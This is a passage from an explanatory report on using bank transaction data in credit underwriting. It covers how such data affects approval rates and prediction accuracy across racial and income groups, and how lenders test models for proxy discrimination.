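Savings may also be held elsewhere. Even the JPMorgan Chase Institute cannot directly observe a household's total cash. Its figures for May 2025 showed bank balances 23% above their 2019 level, compared with the 40% that past growth would have suggested. Once it allowed for money in investment accounts, however, total cash reserves had been growing since mid-2024. According to the Associated Press's *More Americans shift money from checking and savings to accounts with investment income* (2025), checking and savings balances were typically just over $1,000 in the lowest quarter of incomes and above $8,000 in the highest. The real gap in reserves is probably wider, because high-income households have been at least twice as likely as low-income ones to invest in recent years.

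A lender that sees only a checking account will therefore underestimate some well-off applicants. Those applicants can correct this by linking a second account, which someone without savings cannot do. Applicants can also leave out an account that would hurt them, such as an overdrawn one at another bank.

Shared finances can make an applicant look better or worse off than she is. Suppose a couple pay both salaries into a joint account and the wife applies for a loan in her own name. A model that counts every deposit as her income will overestimate what she earns. If she instead pays for groceries and childcare from her own account while her husband keeps their savings in his, her record will show heavy spending and a low balance even though the household is comfortable. The JPMorgan Chase data had a similar limitation, because they classified each family by the race of its primary account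 holder.

Software also misreads transactions that are in the record. The Alan Turing Institute's *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), a report on work with Mastercard that used synthetic customers, describes measurement bias as features that are inaccurate or inconsistent across groups. Rent is probably an example, because a payment to a large property company is easy to recognise, but a transfer to a landlord's personal account can look like a gift to a friend.

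Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and half the people in each pay their rent reliably. These reliable tenants default on loans at a rate of 4%, and everyone else at 8%. The software recognises the rent payments of 95% of the reliable tenants in A but only 70% of those in B. Across both groups, people with recognised rent then default at 4% and all others at 7.4%. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 5%, it turns away 5% of A's reliable tenants and 30% of B's, although the two groups are equally likely to repay. It is unclear how large such errors are in commercial products, or how much they differ between groups.

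Some applicants will not share their records. If only about 30% agree, as ClearScore reported for Britain, a model trained on shared accounts uses data from a minority who may differ from everyone else. A lender might then treat refusal as a warning sign, since people in financial trouble have a reason to hide their statements. People whose statements reveal an illness or their religion also have a reason to refuse, one unrelated to repayment.

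### Less accurate scores for minority and low-income applicants

Thin records make predictions incomplete and less accurate. The best evidence comes from credit bureau files rather than bank accounts. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers to property records and marketing data, and studied people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses. To include people whom mortgage lenders had refused, they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a non-mortgage debt, such as a credit card or car loan, within two years.

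The score Blattner and Nelson tested, VantageScore 3.0, had an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. One reason may be that models fit the majority best, as Kim and colleagues warned. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 credit report variables. They trained a separate model for each group, and also tried giving the smaller groups more weight in a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much, whether they used logistic regression or machine learning.

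Differences in credit records explained more of the accuracy gap, about half of it. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score also worked less well for people with a serious past default, which was more common among minority applicants too. Most of the remaining gap was among people with clean records. Adding data on payday loans did not reduce it, and Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority applicants with clean records may face more income shocks that nobody can foresee.

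A less accurate score can hurt a group even if it is right on average. A careful lender gives an unreliable score less weight and relies more on what it knows about the average applicant. Suppose applicants' true creditworthiness has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated creditworthiness is above 1. Each score equals the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ, so the best estimate is the score divided by (1 + σ²). If σ is 0.5 for one group, a score of 1.5 gives an estimate of 1.2, and the lender approves the loan. If σ is 1.1 for another group, the same score gives an estimate of 0.68, and the lender refuses. The lender approves 13% of the first group and 7% of the second, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. The effect reverses if the average applicant is good enough to approve, because noise then makes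 bad risks harder to detect.

The ratio in this example, 2.2, is Blattner and Nelson's estimate of how much larger the standard deviation of the noise is for minority mortgage applicants. They used it to simulate mortgage lending with equally precise scores for everyone and no change in applicants' underlying risk. Minority applicants' approval rate rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, which closed about half of the gap with other applicants. Low-income applicants' approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also revealed applicants whom lenders should have refused.

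In another simulation, Blattner and Nelson removed everything lenders knew except the credit score, and wrongful refusals became more unequal. This gives some reason to hope that bank records would help people with thin credit files. How much they would help depends on how well they describe those people, and someone who has borrowed little may also have an account with few transactions.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody saw

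Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so a lender cannot check its model on everyone who applies. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) illustrates it with a bank that receives thousands of online loan applications a day.

Lenders can lack repayment records for most of their applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 2012 applications to LendingClub, a US online lender. The data include 337,277 rejected applications and 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default. If none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants would be 2.2%, and if all of them would have, it would be 88.6%. Neither extreme is believable, but the repayment records alone cannot narrow the range.

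This matters for fairness tests because a lender can appear to treat its borrowers fairly while treating refused applicants unfairly. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a disparity measured among accepted people ignores any disparity among those rejected. A lender can easily compare approval rates without knowing who would repay, but to work out what share of each group's good payers it refused, it has to estimate which refused applicants would have repaid.

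Modellers have several ways to make that estimate. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) proposes using a simple model to assign outcomes only to the rejected applicants for whom its predictions are confident, then training a different type of model on the enlarged data. Using two types of model reduces the risk that the second will amplify the errors of the first. The assigned outcomes are still guesses based on the behaviour of people whom the lender approved. Blattner and Nelson's use of applicants' other loans provides better evidence, but only for applicants who have another loan. More than 90% of their mortgage applicants had one. The method cannot be used for people who have never had credit, whom lenders most hope to reach with bank data.

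Past refusals can therefore keep a lender from discovering that its rule is mistaken. In the earlier example with 400 high-risk people from group B, half had steady wages and badly timed bills, and only 5% of that half defaulted. A lender that had always refused people with overdrafts would have no repayment records for them, so it could not detect the error from its data. It could detect it by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though some of them would default.

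### Whether lenders should be free to price real risk

Lenders argue that they must be able to charge for risk or refuse it, whatever its cause. If Nora's lender ignored low balances, it would approve more people who could not repay, and they would end up with damaged credit records while other customers covered the losses. Some evidence supports this. Households with equal reserves react to lost income in much the same way, whatever their race. Blattner and Nelson also found that, among borrowers whom mortgage lenders had only just approved, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted, which suggests that lenders were not holding minority applicants to a stricter standard.

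But this argument only justifies unequal outcomes that reflect actual differences in risk. It doesn't justify turning away good tenants because software failed to recognise their rent, or refusing profitable immigrants because the company judged its staff on early defaults. In the mortgage simulation, half of the approval gap between minority and other applicants closed without any change in applicants' risk.

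Critics also object that lenders helped create the risk they now measure. Ganong and colleagues attribute the racial wealth gap at least partly to historical barriers that kept Black and Hispanic households from building assets. Blattner and Nelson describe a possible cycle in which people whom lenders refuse have less chance to build a record, the thin record makes their scores less accurate, and less accurate scores lead to more refusals. In the Federal Reserve survey, lenders refused 54% of Black applicants or offered them less credit than they wanted, more than twice the rate for white applicants. A gap remained after the Federal Reserve controlled for income and age, but these controls don't rule out differences in credit history.

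The price of credit can also add to the risk, as Rosamond pointed out. If Nora borrows $3,000 for a year at 12% interest, she pays about $267 a month. At 36% she pays about $301. The extra monthly cost is roughly what her bank charges for one overdraft. Borrowing can also produce the entries that mark an applicant as risky. The Federal Reserve found that 11% of people who used "buy now, pay later" loans had a repayment trigger an overdraft or insufficient-funds fee in the past year.

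These objections weaken the claim that a price is fair because it reflects risk, but they don't show that Nora would benefit if her lender ignored her balance. A loan she can't repay will hurt her whatever the reason for her lack of savings. The JPMorgan Chase Institute mostly proposes policies outside lending, such as better unemployment insurance, more predictable work schedules and cheaper childcare. Lenders can reduce some of the risk themselves, for example by collecting Nora's payments on the Fridays when her wages arrive.

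## What transaction data has done to approvals and accuracy across groups

In the most thorough public test so far, adding bank records to credit bureau data made default predictions slightly more accurate for every racial and income group the researchers compared. Approvals rose a little overall but fell somewhat for lower-income applicants. The gap in approvals between white applicants and Black and Hispanic applicants stayed about the same.

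### Eight models for the same borrowers

In the 2025 FinRegLab study, Zhao and Cochran trained logistic regression and XGBoost models on four sets of inputs: bureau data, account data, both together, and account data with a ready-made credit score. They compared the eight models on 107,789 observations held out of training, from people who opened credit accounts in July 2018, November 2018 or March 2019. Everyone in the data had been approved by at least one lender, so the results can't show how the models would treat people whom every lender refuses.

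To simulate lending, Zhao and Cochran approved anyone whose predicted chance of default within a year was 3% or less, a limit typical of mainstream lenders. They weighted the sample so that its credit scores matched those of people nationwide who opened new accounts. The last column below shows the share of all eventual defaulters whom each model would have approved, so lower is better.

| Inputs | Method | AUC | Approved | Defaulters approved |
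|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau data | Logistic | 0.865 | 65.2% | 12.4% |
| Bureau and account data | Logistic | 0.868 | 65.7% | 13.1% |
| Bureau data | XGBoost | 0.883 | 67.7% | 11.2% |
| Bureau and account data | XGBoost | 0.885 | 68.2% | 11.8% |
| Credit score alone | (ready-made) | 0.866 | 65.2% | 12.0% |
| Score and account data | Logistic | 0.870 | 66.3% | 12.5% |
| Score and account data | XGBoost | 0.872 | 65.6% | 11.7% |
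| Account data alone | Logistic | 0.782 | 68.4% | – |
| Account data alone | XGBoost | 0.799 | 68.7% | about double the other XGBoost models |

Changing the model had a larger effect than adding account data. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost on bureau data raised approvals by 2.5 percentage points while approving fewer people who defaulted. Adding account data to the logistic model raised approvals by 0.5 points, or 0.8% in relative terms. Zhao and Cochran estimate that a 4% rise would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts a year, so the 0.8% rise from account data would mean about 400,000.

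In a short summary of the study, Zhao and Cochran say that the two changes can improve access "without increasing lenders' default risk". That holds for switching to XGBoost and for making both changes together, but not quite for adding account data alone to the logistic model at the 3% limit. In that case, the share of defaulters approved rose proportionally more than approvals did, so the default rate among approved borrowers would have been about 5% higher (for example, 1.05% instead of 1.00%). The difference may be partly chance, since the test sample contained only 2,468 defaulters and 0.7% of them is about 17 people.

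JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, two large consumer lenders, paid for the study. One of the three national credit bureaus assembled the data, and several companies that sell cash-flow scores commented on the work. These firms have an interest in results that favour account data, but the published tables include several unfavourable findings, most of them in the breakdown by group.

### Approvals by race, income and past credit trouble

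The data contained no self-reported race, so the bureau inferred race from people's names and addresses. Zhao and Cochran report that, by the bureau's own calculation, this method is 94% accurate across more than 130 groups. Errors would tend to make the groups look more alike than they are. Zhao and Cochran compared white people with a combined group of Black and Hispanic people, and left out Asian people because their financial measures tended to fall between those of the other two groups. They made no comparison by sex, age or disability.

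They measured income as the total money that entered a person's accounts over the past year, and split people into two groups at $51,000. They also divided people by credit history. In the table below, "recent trouble" means a payment at least 60 days late in the past six months, or something worse, such as a foreclosure, in the past two years. The figures are approval rates at the 3% limit.

| Group | Bureau data, logistic | Both, logistic | Bureau data, XGBoost | Both, XGBoost | Account data alone, logistic |
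|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69.0% | 69.6% | 71.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Black or Hispanic | 56.7% | 56.7% | 60.2% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| *Gap (points)* | *12.3* | *12.9* | *11.3* | *11.2* | *10.1* |
| Over $51,000 | 69.9% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| Up to $51,000 | 40.3% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 42.0% | 34.9% |
| *Gap (points)* | *29.6* | *32.3* | *29.3* | *31.1* | *39.8* |
| No past trouble | 90.8% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 84.7% |
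| Older trouble | 48.2% | 48.8% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 56.8% |
| Recent trouble | 8.5% | 9.6% | 13.1% | 15.0% | 33.6% |

Adding account data to the logistic model raised approval rates by 0.66 percentage points for white applicants and 0.05 for Black and Hispanic applicants, so the gap grew from 12.3 to 12.9 points. With XGBoost, adding the data narrowed the gap by 0.1 points. Zhao and Cochran repeated the simulation for lenders that accept a predicted risk of up to 5% or 7%, and the gap moved by no more than 0.3 points in either direction. They tested whether differences between models could be due to chance but did not report such a test for changes in the gap.

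Combining account data with an existing credit score in a logistic model widened the racial gap by 0.3 to 0.4 points at all three limits and lowered approvals of lower-income applicants by 3.2 to 4.3 points. Zhao and Cochran suggest this combination as a manageable option for lenders unwilling to adopt machine learning. Many small banks may well try this version of cash-flow underwriting first.

Predictions improved for both racial groups. The most accurate model, XGBoost with bureau and transaction data, had an AUC of 0.874 for Black and Hispanic people and 0.886 for white people. Logistic regression on bureau data alone had AUCs of 0.846 and 0.870, so the gap between the groups halved. Most of the improvement again came from switching to XGBoost rather than from adding transaction data. This is more encouraging than Blattner and Nelson's finding that better algorithms did little to close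 the accuracy gap between minority applicants and others. However, the FinRegLab sample was unusually prosperous, with 83% of its Black and Hispanic members in the higher-income group.

### Why lower-income applicants lost approvals

Predictions also became more accurate for people with incomes up to $51,000, yet both methods approved fewer of them with account data. Bureau files don't include income, so a model that uses only the file has to give the same score to two people with identical borrowing histories, even if one takes home $30,000 and the other $90,000. In this sample, 5.0% of the lower-income group defaulted, compared with 1.8% of the higher-income group. Account data probably let the models detect part of that difference.

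Zhao and Cochran point out that the models with account data approved fewer lower-income people who went on to default, which spares people from loans they can't repay. With account data, the logistic model approved 5.6% of lower-income defaulters, down from 6.7% without it. But it also approved about 18 fewer people per 1,000 lower-income applicants, and most of them would have repaid. If 50 of the 1,000 would default, as in the sample, the number of defaulters approved falls by less than one, so the other 17 or so people refused would have kept up their payments.

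Such a result is normal for a strict limit, because someone with a predicted risk just above 3% still has a nearly 97% chance of repaying. A lender using a more accurate model can therefore refuse more good payers in a group if the model raises that group's average predicted risk. The study's measure of income may exaggerate the effect somewhat. Someone who linked only one of several accounts would appear poor in both the researchers' income groups and the data used to score them.

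People with recent credit trouble gained most. Their approval rate rose from 8.5% with the older method and bureau data to 15.0% with XGBoost and both bureau and account data. Account data contributed one to two percentage points of that increase. This fits the argument that lenders can use bank records to distinguish a borrower who has recovered from one who is still falling behind. The gain is also somewhat relevant to race, because 12% of the Black and Hispanic observations involved recent trouble, compared with 7% of the white ones.

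The models that used only account data showed this pattern most strongly. They had no information about past defaults, so the logistic version approved a third of the people with recent credit trouble and had the smallest racial gap of any model. It also had the largest income gap, at almost 40 points. A lender that used only bank account data would approve more people with damaged credit and fewer people with little money, and it would make more mistakes about both groups.

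### More approvals and a wider gap

Transaction data can widen access to credit without narrowing the gap between groups. Suppose a lender that uses bureau data approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 550 of 1,000 from group B. It then checks the bank accounts of everyone it refused and approves those who have a month's spending saved, because such people rarely default. If 30% of the refused applicants in group A have that much saved, but only 10% in group B do, total approvals rise to 790 in group A and 595 in group B, and the gap grows from 150 to 195.

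| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved on bureau data | 700 | 550 | 150 |
| Refused at first, but with savings | 90 | 45 | |
| Approved after the account check | 790 | 595 | 195 |

Nobody loses a loan, and 45 more people in group B get one. The gap still grows from 15 to 19.5 percentage points, because the new evidence leads to approval for more of A's refused applicants than of B's.

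The gap would shrink if B's applicants were refused more for short credit records than for low savings. If 40% of B's refused applicants had a month's spending saved, the lender would approve another 180 of them, for a total of 730, and the gap would be 6 points. In the United States, Black and Hispanic households have much smaller reserves on average, so using transaction data would tend to widen the gap. But minority applicants also more often have short credit records, which would tend to make the data narrow it. The FinRegLab results suggest that these effects roughly cancel out for people who already have a credit score.

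Approval rates and interest rates can also change in different ways. In the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, machine learning widened racial differences in interest rates. According to Zhao and Cochran's summary of that study, it also raised acceptance rates modestly for all groups, and most for Black borrowers. Zhao and Cochran did not simulate interest rates in their own study. A lender that used account data to set interest rates could approve more people from every group and still charge some groups more than before.

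### Six lenders that already used account data

An earlier study, FinRegLab's *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), examined actual loans that companies had made with the help of bank records. The consultancy Charles River Associates analysed data from Accion, Brigit, Kabbage, LendUp, Oportun and Petal, none of which was a bank. They offered consumers and small businesses credit ranging from $100 advances to $250,000 credit lines. Five supplied records of more than 90,000 loans, and the sixth supplied only its own analysis of another 20,000. Flourish, a venture fund that invests in financial technology, paid for most of the work, and the Milken Institute, a think tank, supported the part on small businesses.

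Cash-flow measures from account data predicted default well on their own at four of the five lenders with loan records, with AUCs between 0.592 and 0.725. At the fifth, the AUC was 0.572, but few borrowers there had fallen behind. The measures did at least as well as conventional credit data at three of the four lenders where the two could be compared. At the other, the AUC was 0.688 for the cash-flow measures, 0.720 for the credit data and 0.758 for both together. The sixth company's measure of ability to repay was hardly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.532.

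These figures are lower than those from 2025, when even account data alone reached 0.78. The studies are hard to compare because the 2019 lenders served a narrower range of people whom conventional scores often rated as risky, and each lender defined default differently. AUC is usually lower when the people in a sample resemble one another.

The analysts estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses at four of the lenders, and their sex from first names at three. Cash-flow measures predicted default about equally well for likely Black and likely white borrowers, and for women and men. FinRegLab concluded that the measures have predictive value beyond simply being proxies for race or sex, and do not appear to create a disparate impact.

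The evidence supports only the first part of that conclusion and some of the second. A pure proxy, such as the shop in the earlier invented example, can't rank people within a group, so its AUC there would be 0.5. The lenders' measures clearly did better. But irregular pay in the same example also predicts default within both groups, and a fifth of its weight still comes from its link to group membership. Repeated overdrafts predicted default well in both groups and would have excluded three times as many people in one as in the other. Approval rates can differ widely between groups even when accuracy is equal, and FinRegLab acknowledged that it could not calculate approval rates by group. The lenders had not disclosed the rest of their underwriting models or how much weight each measure carried.

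FinRegLab found that between 28% and 64% of borrowers at three lenders lived in ZIP codes where most residents belonged to racial minorities. At three lenders, roughly half the borrowers had conventional scores below about 650. The companies evidently reached people whom banks often turn away, but lending to such customers was their business, so the figures don't establish how many of the loans depended on account data.

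### People without a credit score

The CFPB's *Looking at credit scores only tells part of the story*, an analysis by the US consumer finance regulator, examined whether cash flow data helps predict repayment among people with the same credit score. The researchers linked credit reports to answers from a 2019 survey about household finances, rather than to bank records. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Blog Post Favoring Use of Self-Reported Cash Flow Data* (2023), people with at least $3,000 in checking and savings were almost 70% less likely to fall seriously behind on payments than others with the same score.

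The corresponding figure was close to 40% for people who saved regularly without overdrafts, and 20% for those who had no trouble paying bills, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Research Finds Cash Flow Should Be Used With Credit Reports*. The sample included only hundreds of people, too few for a useful comparison between racial groups, and all had credit scores under 720. But the CFPB had no product to sell, and its results agree with FinRegLab's on the main point, that a bank balance contains information missing from a credit score.

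People with no credit score should gain the most, but the evidence about them is the most limited. Zhao and Cochran estimate that lenders could use bank records to assess between 18 and 40 million US adults without a score. They started from 50 million unscored adults, a figure based on applying 2010 percentages to today's population. In June 2025 the regulator estimated that 12.5% of adults, or about 32 million people, had no score in 2020. If four-fifths of them have usable bank records, as the 40 million estimate assumes, lenders could assess about 26 million.

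Scoring these people is only a first step, since some of the scores will be bad. Zhao and Cochran believe their results would have been stronger if the sample had included more of these people, whom lenders often refuse outright, but they say the data can't confirm this. They also cite research from outside the United States, including a study in Peru, which found that using data on bank and other non-credit transactions benefited borrowers with and without a credit history. A second 2025 FinRegLab study, on small businesses, found that cash-flow data improved predictions most for owners with low personal credit scores, especially those with young firms.

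### Online and face-to-face mortgages

Lenders that use account data usually also let software make the decision, and automation can affect discrimination whatever data the software uses. The best-known evidence comes from a study of mortgages, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, in which Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) looked for differences between racial groups that credit risk could not explain. For many US mortgages, the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear the cost of default and charge the lender a set fee for it. If a Black and a white borrower fall into the same fee category but pay different interest rates, the lender's own risk of losing money can't explain the difference.

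According to FinRegLab's summary of the working paper, unexplained differences in price fell substantially between 2009 and 2015, while automated underwriting and online competition spread. Lenders that relied heavily on online applications and automated decisions showed no unexplained differences in whom they accepted. Their prices still differed by race, though less than those of face-to-face lenders. The version published in 2022 made more cautious claims about prices. For mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac backed in the earlier period, it found similar racial differences in price at online and other lenders.

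None of these decisions depended on records of applicants' spending. The mortgage results support the view that automation removes some of the prejudice in individual approvals. They are less reassuring about prices, which a lender can raise for people who seem unlikely to shop around. They also can't show what happens when the software can read the applicant's bank statement as well.

### Evidence on balances, but little on shopping

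Nearly all the favourable evidence is about balances, total flows and regular obligations. Zhao and Cochran let their models use transaction categories for limited purposes, such as separating rent, loan payments, utilities and insurance from optional spending, and salaries and pensions from less regular income. Bank descriptions helped identify recurring payments and overdrafts. The logistic models with account data relied mostly on low or negative balances, steady income, the trend in the balance, recent outflows and debt relative to income. Nothing in the researchers' description of the features suggests that the models would have used the recipient of Nora's $40 gift.

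The study also gave every model that used account data both basic and category-based features, and did not report results without the categories. A lender therefore can't tell from the study whether the categories improved predictions enough to matter or helped one group more than another.

The measures used by lenders in FinRegLab's 2019 study included the ratio of income to expenses, minimum balances and how often balances were negative. FinRegLab never saw the underlying transactions and agreed to keep the individual variables secret, so outsiders can't check whether any of the variables reflected where people shopped. The regulator's survey analysis used savings, overdrafts and trouble paying bills.

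Nubank and Revolut reported gains in accuracy from models trained on whole sequences of transactions, but they averaged these gains over their customers, so the results don't show whether approvals differed by race or sex. The Edinburgh researchers' simulated lender used spending categories and produced disparities between groups, but it ranked people by their risk of money trouble rather than default, and had no bureau score for comparison.

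No public study appears to have scored the same applicants with and without merchant names or detailed spending categories, checked the predictions against repayment, and reported approvals by protected group. Results for balances are a poor substitute. A low balance leaves any customer with less money for the next instalment, but the name of a grocer or a church is much less closely related to ability to pay and more closely related to who the customer is. Adding merchant names could therefore raise accuracy about as much as adding balances does, but have a quite different effect on the gap between groups.

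## Testing for proxies and reducing their effect

Before a lender scores applicants using merchant names, it can test how adding them to its credit model would affect different groups. US lenders subject to fair-lending law have run such testing programs for decades, but outsiders knew very little about them until *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gave the first empirical account of how lenders test for algorithmic discrimination and try to reduce it. Lenders need several tests because a model can pass one and fail another.

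### Predicting the trait from the inputs

A lender can repeat what the Edinburgh researchers did and train a model to predict a protected characteristic, such as sex, from the inputs to its credit model. It tests the predictions on people left out of the training data. It then randomly shuffles the sex labels among applicants and retrains the model, many times, to measure how accurate the predictions would be by chance. If the real labels give clearly better predictions than the shuffled ones, the inputs contain information about sex.

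Accuracy can be misleading if one group is much larger than the other. The Alan Turing Institute, working with Mastercard, ran a test of this kind on synthetic data that imitated a year of card spending by a million customers. Using 20 features, XGBoost predicted whether a customer was over or under 40 with 72.13% accuracy. But 72.09% of the customers were in the larger age group, so always guessing that group would have been almost as accurate. The model correctly identified only 519 of the 55,611 people in the smaller group. For sex, the accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 55.6% for always guessing the larger group.

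The figures hardly support the report's description of these results as evidence of "strong dependencies" between spending and the traits. They also don't show that real card records conceal age and sex, because most of the synthetic features clustered at two extremes and the participants thought the data contained too little information for good predictions. Their models also forecast spending in nine industries, not repayment.

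Even if the inputs clearly predict sex, that doesn't show that a credit model uses the information. The lender can learn more by trying to predict sex from the credit score alone. If the score predicts sex no better than chance, it contains no usable information about sex, even if the inputs do.

### Comparing approval rates

The adverse impact ratio is a protected group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. If a lender approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, the ratio for group B is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. Under US hiring guidelines adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Kumar and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has given no official guidance on how to measure adverse impact in credit.

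In FinRegLab's 2025 study, the logistic model with bureau data has an approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants that is 0.82 times the rate for white applicants. Adding account data lowers this ratio to 0.81, while XGBoost with both kinds of data reaches 0.84. All three ratios pass the four-fifths rule. Adding account data to the logistic model also lowers the ratio between lower- and higher-income applicants from 0.58 to 0.54, but income isn't a protected characteristic.

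The ratio is close to 1 when a lender approves nearly everyone, even if refusal rates differ widely. With approval rates of 98% and 95%, it is 0.97, although applicants in the second group are two and a half times as likely to be refused. The ratio also doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. If a lender approves 24 of 30 applicants from A and 18 of 30 from B, the ratio is 0.75, but a gap at least this large would arise about 9% of the time if both groups had the same chance of approval. With 100,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 80% and 79% differ by far more than chance would explain, yet the ratio is 0.99. A lender therefore needs a significance test as well as the ratio.

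Both measures depend on where the lender sets its cut-off. The standardized mean difference does not. It is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the Federal Reserve economists' 2012 study, white people averaged 54.2 and Black people 25.7 on a scale of ranks from 0 to 100. Such ranks have a standard deviation of about 29, so the standardized difference is about 1.

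According to Kumar and colleagues, higher courts have generally expected plaintiffs to compare qualified applicants, so overall approval rates alone are usually not enough.

### Comparing error rates and calibration

Once borrowers have had time to repay, the lender can check its mistakes. The table applies four measures to the earlier example, in which the lender uses a score to sort 1,000 people from each group into bands with default rates of 2% and 20%, and refuses everyone in the 20% band.

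| Measure | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 80% | 60% | −0.20 |
| Good payers approved | 83% | 65% | −0.18 |
| Eventual defaulters approved | 29% | 13% | −0.16 |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 98% | 98% | 0 |

The average odds difference, which is the mean of the second and third differences, is −0.17 here. Some researchers call a model fair if such measures lie between −0.10 and 0.10. By that standard, the score fails on approvals and error rates but passes on the repayment rate of approved borrowers. A lender could truthfully publish only the last line.

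To check calibration, the lender divides applicants into narrow score bands and compares the groups' default rates within each band. This example passes that test too. Measuring error rates and checking calibration both require repayment records, which lenders lack for the people they refused.

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that fair lending has focused too narrowly on equal approval rates and interest rates and overlooked other disparities. For example, a lender could approve 60% of applicants in each of two groups, choosing carefully in one and almost at random in the other. The adverse impact ratio would be 1, but in the second group the lender would reject many applicants who would have repaid and approve others who go on to default.

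### Checking one input at a time

In a 2021 law article, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues proposed the input accountability test. Their example is a prison that hires guards by height because the job requires strength. Men are stronger on average, so strength accounts for some of the link between height and sex. But if women are still shorter than men of the same strength, the height rule penalises them for something the job doesn't require, and the prison should stop using it.

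In credit decisions, the lender regresses an input on a measure of credit risk. This splits the input into a part that risk explains and a remainder. If the remainder is correlated with the protected characteristic, the input fails the test.

The result depends heavily on how the lender measures risk. In the invented example where 20% of A and 60% of B had repeated overdrafts, overdrafts were a real sign of risk and gained no weight as a proxy. But if the lender measures risk by whether people defaulted, overdrafts fail the test, because 18% of A and 57% of B had repeated overdrafts among those who repaid. The shop, a pure proxy, also fails, with 20% and 60%. Repayment is weak evidence of how risky a borrower was, since most risky borrowers repay. With a perfect measure of risk, overdrafts would pass, but so would the shop, because in the shop example a person's risk depends only on their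 group.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) describes the reverse test, in which the lender predicts default from one input at a time and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated with the trait. Overdrafts now pass and the shop fails, as they should. But any useful input that is equally common in both groups also fails, because it leaves the whole difference in their default rates unexplained. A lender would have to drop it even though it can't be a proxy on its own. Refitting the whole model in a neutral setting, as the Federal Reserve economists did, avoids both problems.

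### Finding the part of a model that acts as a proxy

A bank could favour white neighbourhoods and still report equal approval rates by offering loans in Black neighbourhoods to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) use a similar example to argue that testers need to look inside the model. They count part of the model's calculation as proxy use if that part is strongly associated with a protected trait and affects the decision.

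If X is the result of that part of the calculation and Z is the trait, the association is:

1 − (H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)) / H(X, Z)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other. Because the association depends on prediction in both directions, a ZIP code counts as a strong proxy for race only if it predicts race and race also predicts either the ZIP code or something the model derives from it, such as whether the area is mostly white.

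To measure influence, the tester replaces each applicant's value of X with that of another applicant chosen at random, leaves everything else unchanged, and counts how often the decision changes. Suppose a lender refuses all customers of the shop in the earlier example. Using the shop has an association of 0.07 with group membership, and its influence is 0.48 because 48% of the swaps would reverse the decision. A rule that refuses everyone with repeated overdrafts produces the same two numbers. Datta and colleagues therefore leave the final judgement to a person, who may decide that the lender has a good business reason for using the input.

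The program checks every sub-calculation in a model and flags those that exceed chosen limits for both association with a protected characteristic and influence on the model's output. If a reviewer judges a flagged part unacceptable, the program replaces a nearby part of the calculation with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

The researchers tried this on records of about 48,000 people, treating an income above $50,000 as loan approval. They removed sex from the data, but the first question in the resulting decision tree was about relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife". They also trained a tree without sex on data from 125 Japanese credit applicants, and its first question was whether the applicant was jobless. The association between joblessness and sex was 0.020, four times that between the tree's final decisions and sex, but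 the researchers thought a lender might be able to justify using joblessness.

The method requires access to the model's code and to data on applicants' protected traits, and a lender determined to hide a proxy could defeat it. It also misses cases where many weak proxies scattered through the model add up to a large effect. This is a serious gap for bank records, which can supply hundreds of weak proxies.

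### Estimating race from a name and an address

All of these tests require data on the trait. US mortgage lenders have to record race and sex, but other lenders are generally not allowed to ask. The rules make an exception for lenders that test their own compliance, as long as they tell applicants that answering is voluntary. Kumar and colleagues say few lenders use this exception, and cite speculation that they fear producing evidence against themselves.

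Lenders and regulators therefore estimate race, usually by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

P(r | s), which comes from the census, is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(g | r) is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and an area is home to 0.03% of all Black people and 0.01% of all white people. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.012% for Black people and 0.006% for white people. Someone with that surname in that area therefore has a two-thirds probability of being Black, although most people with the surname are white.

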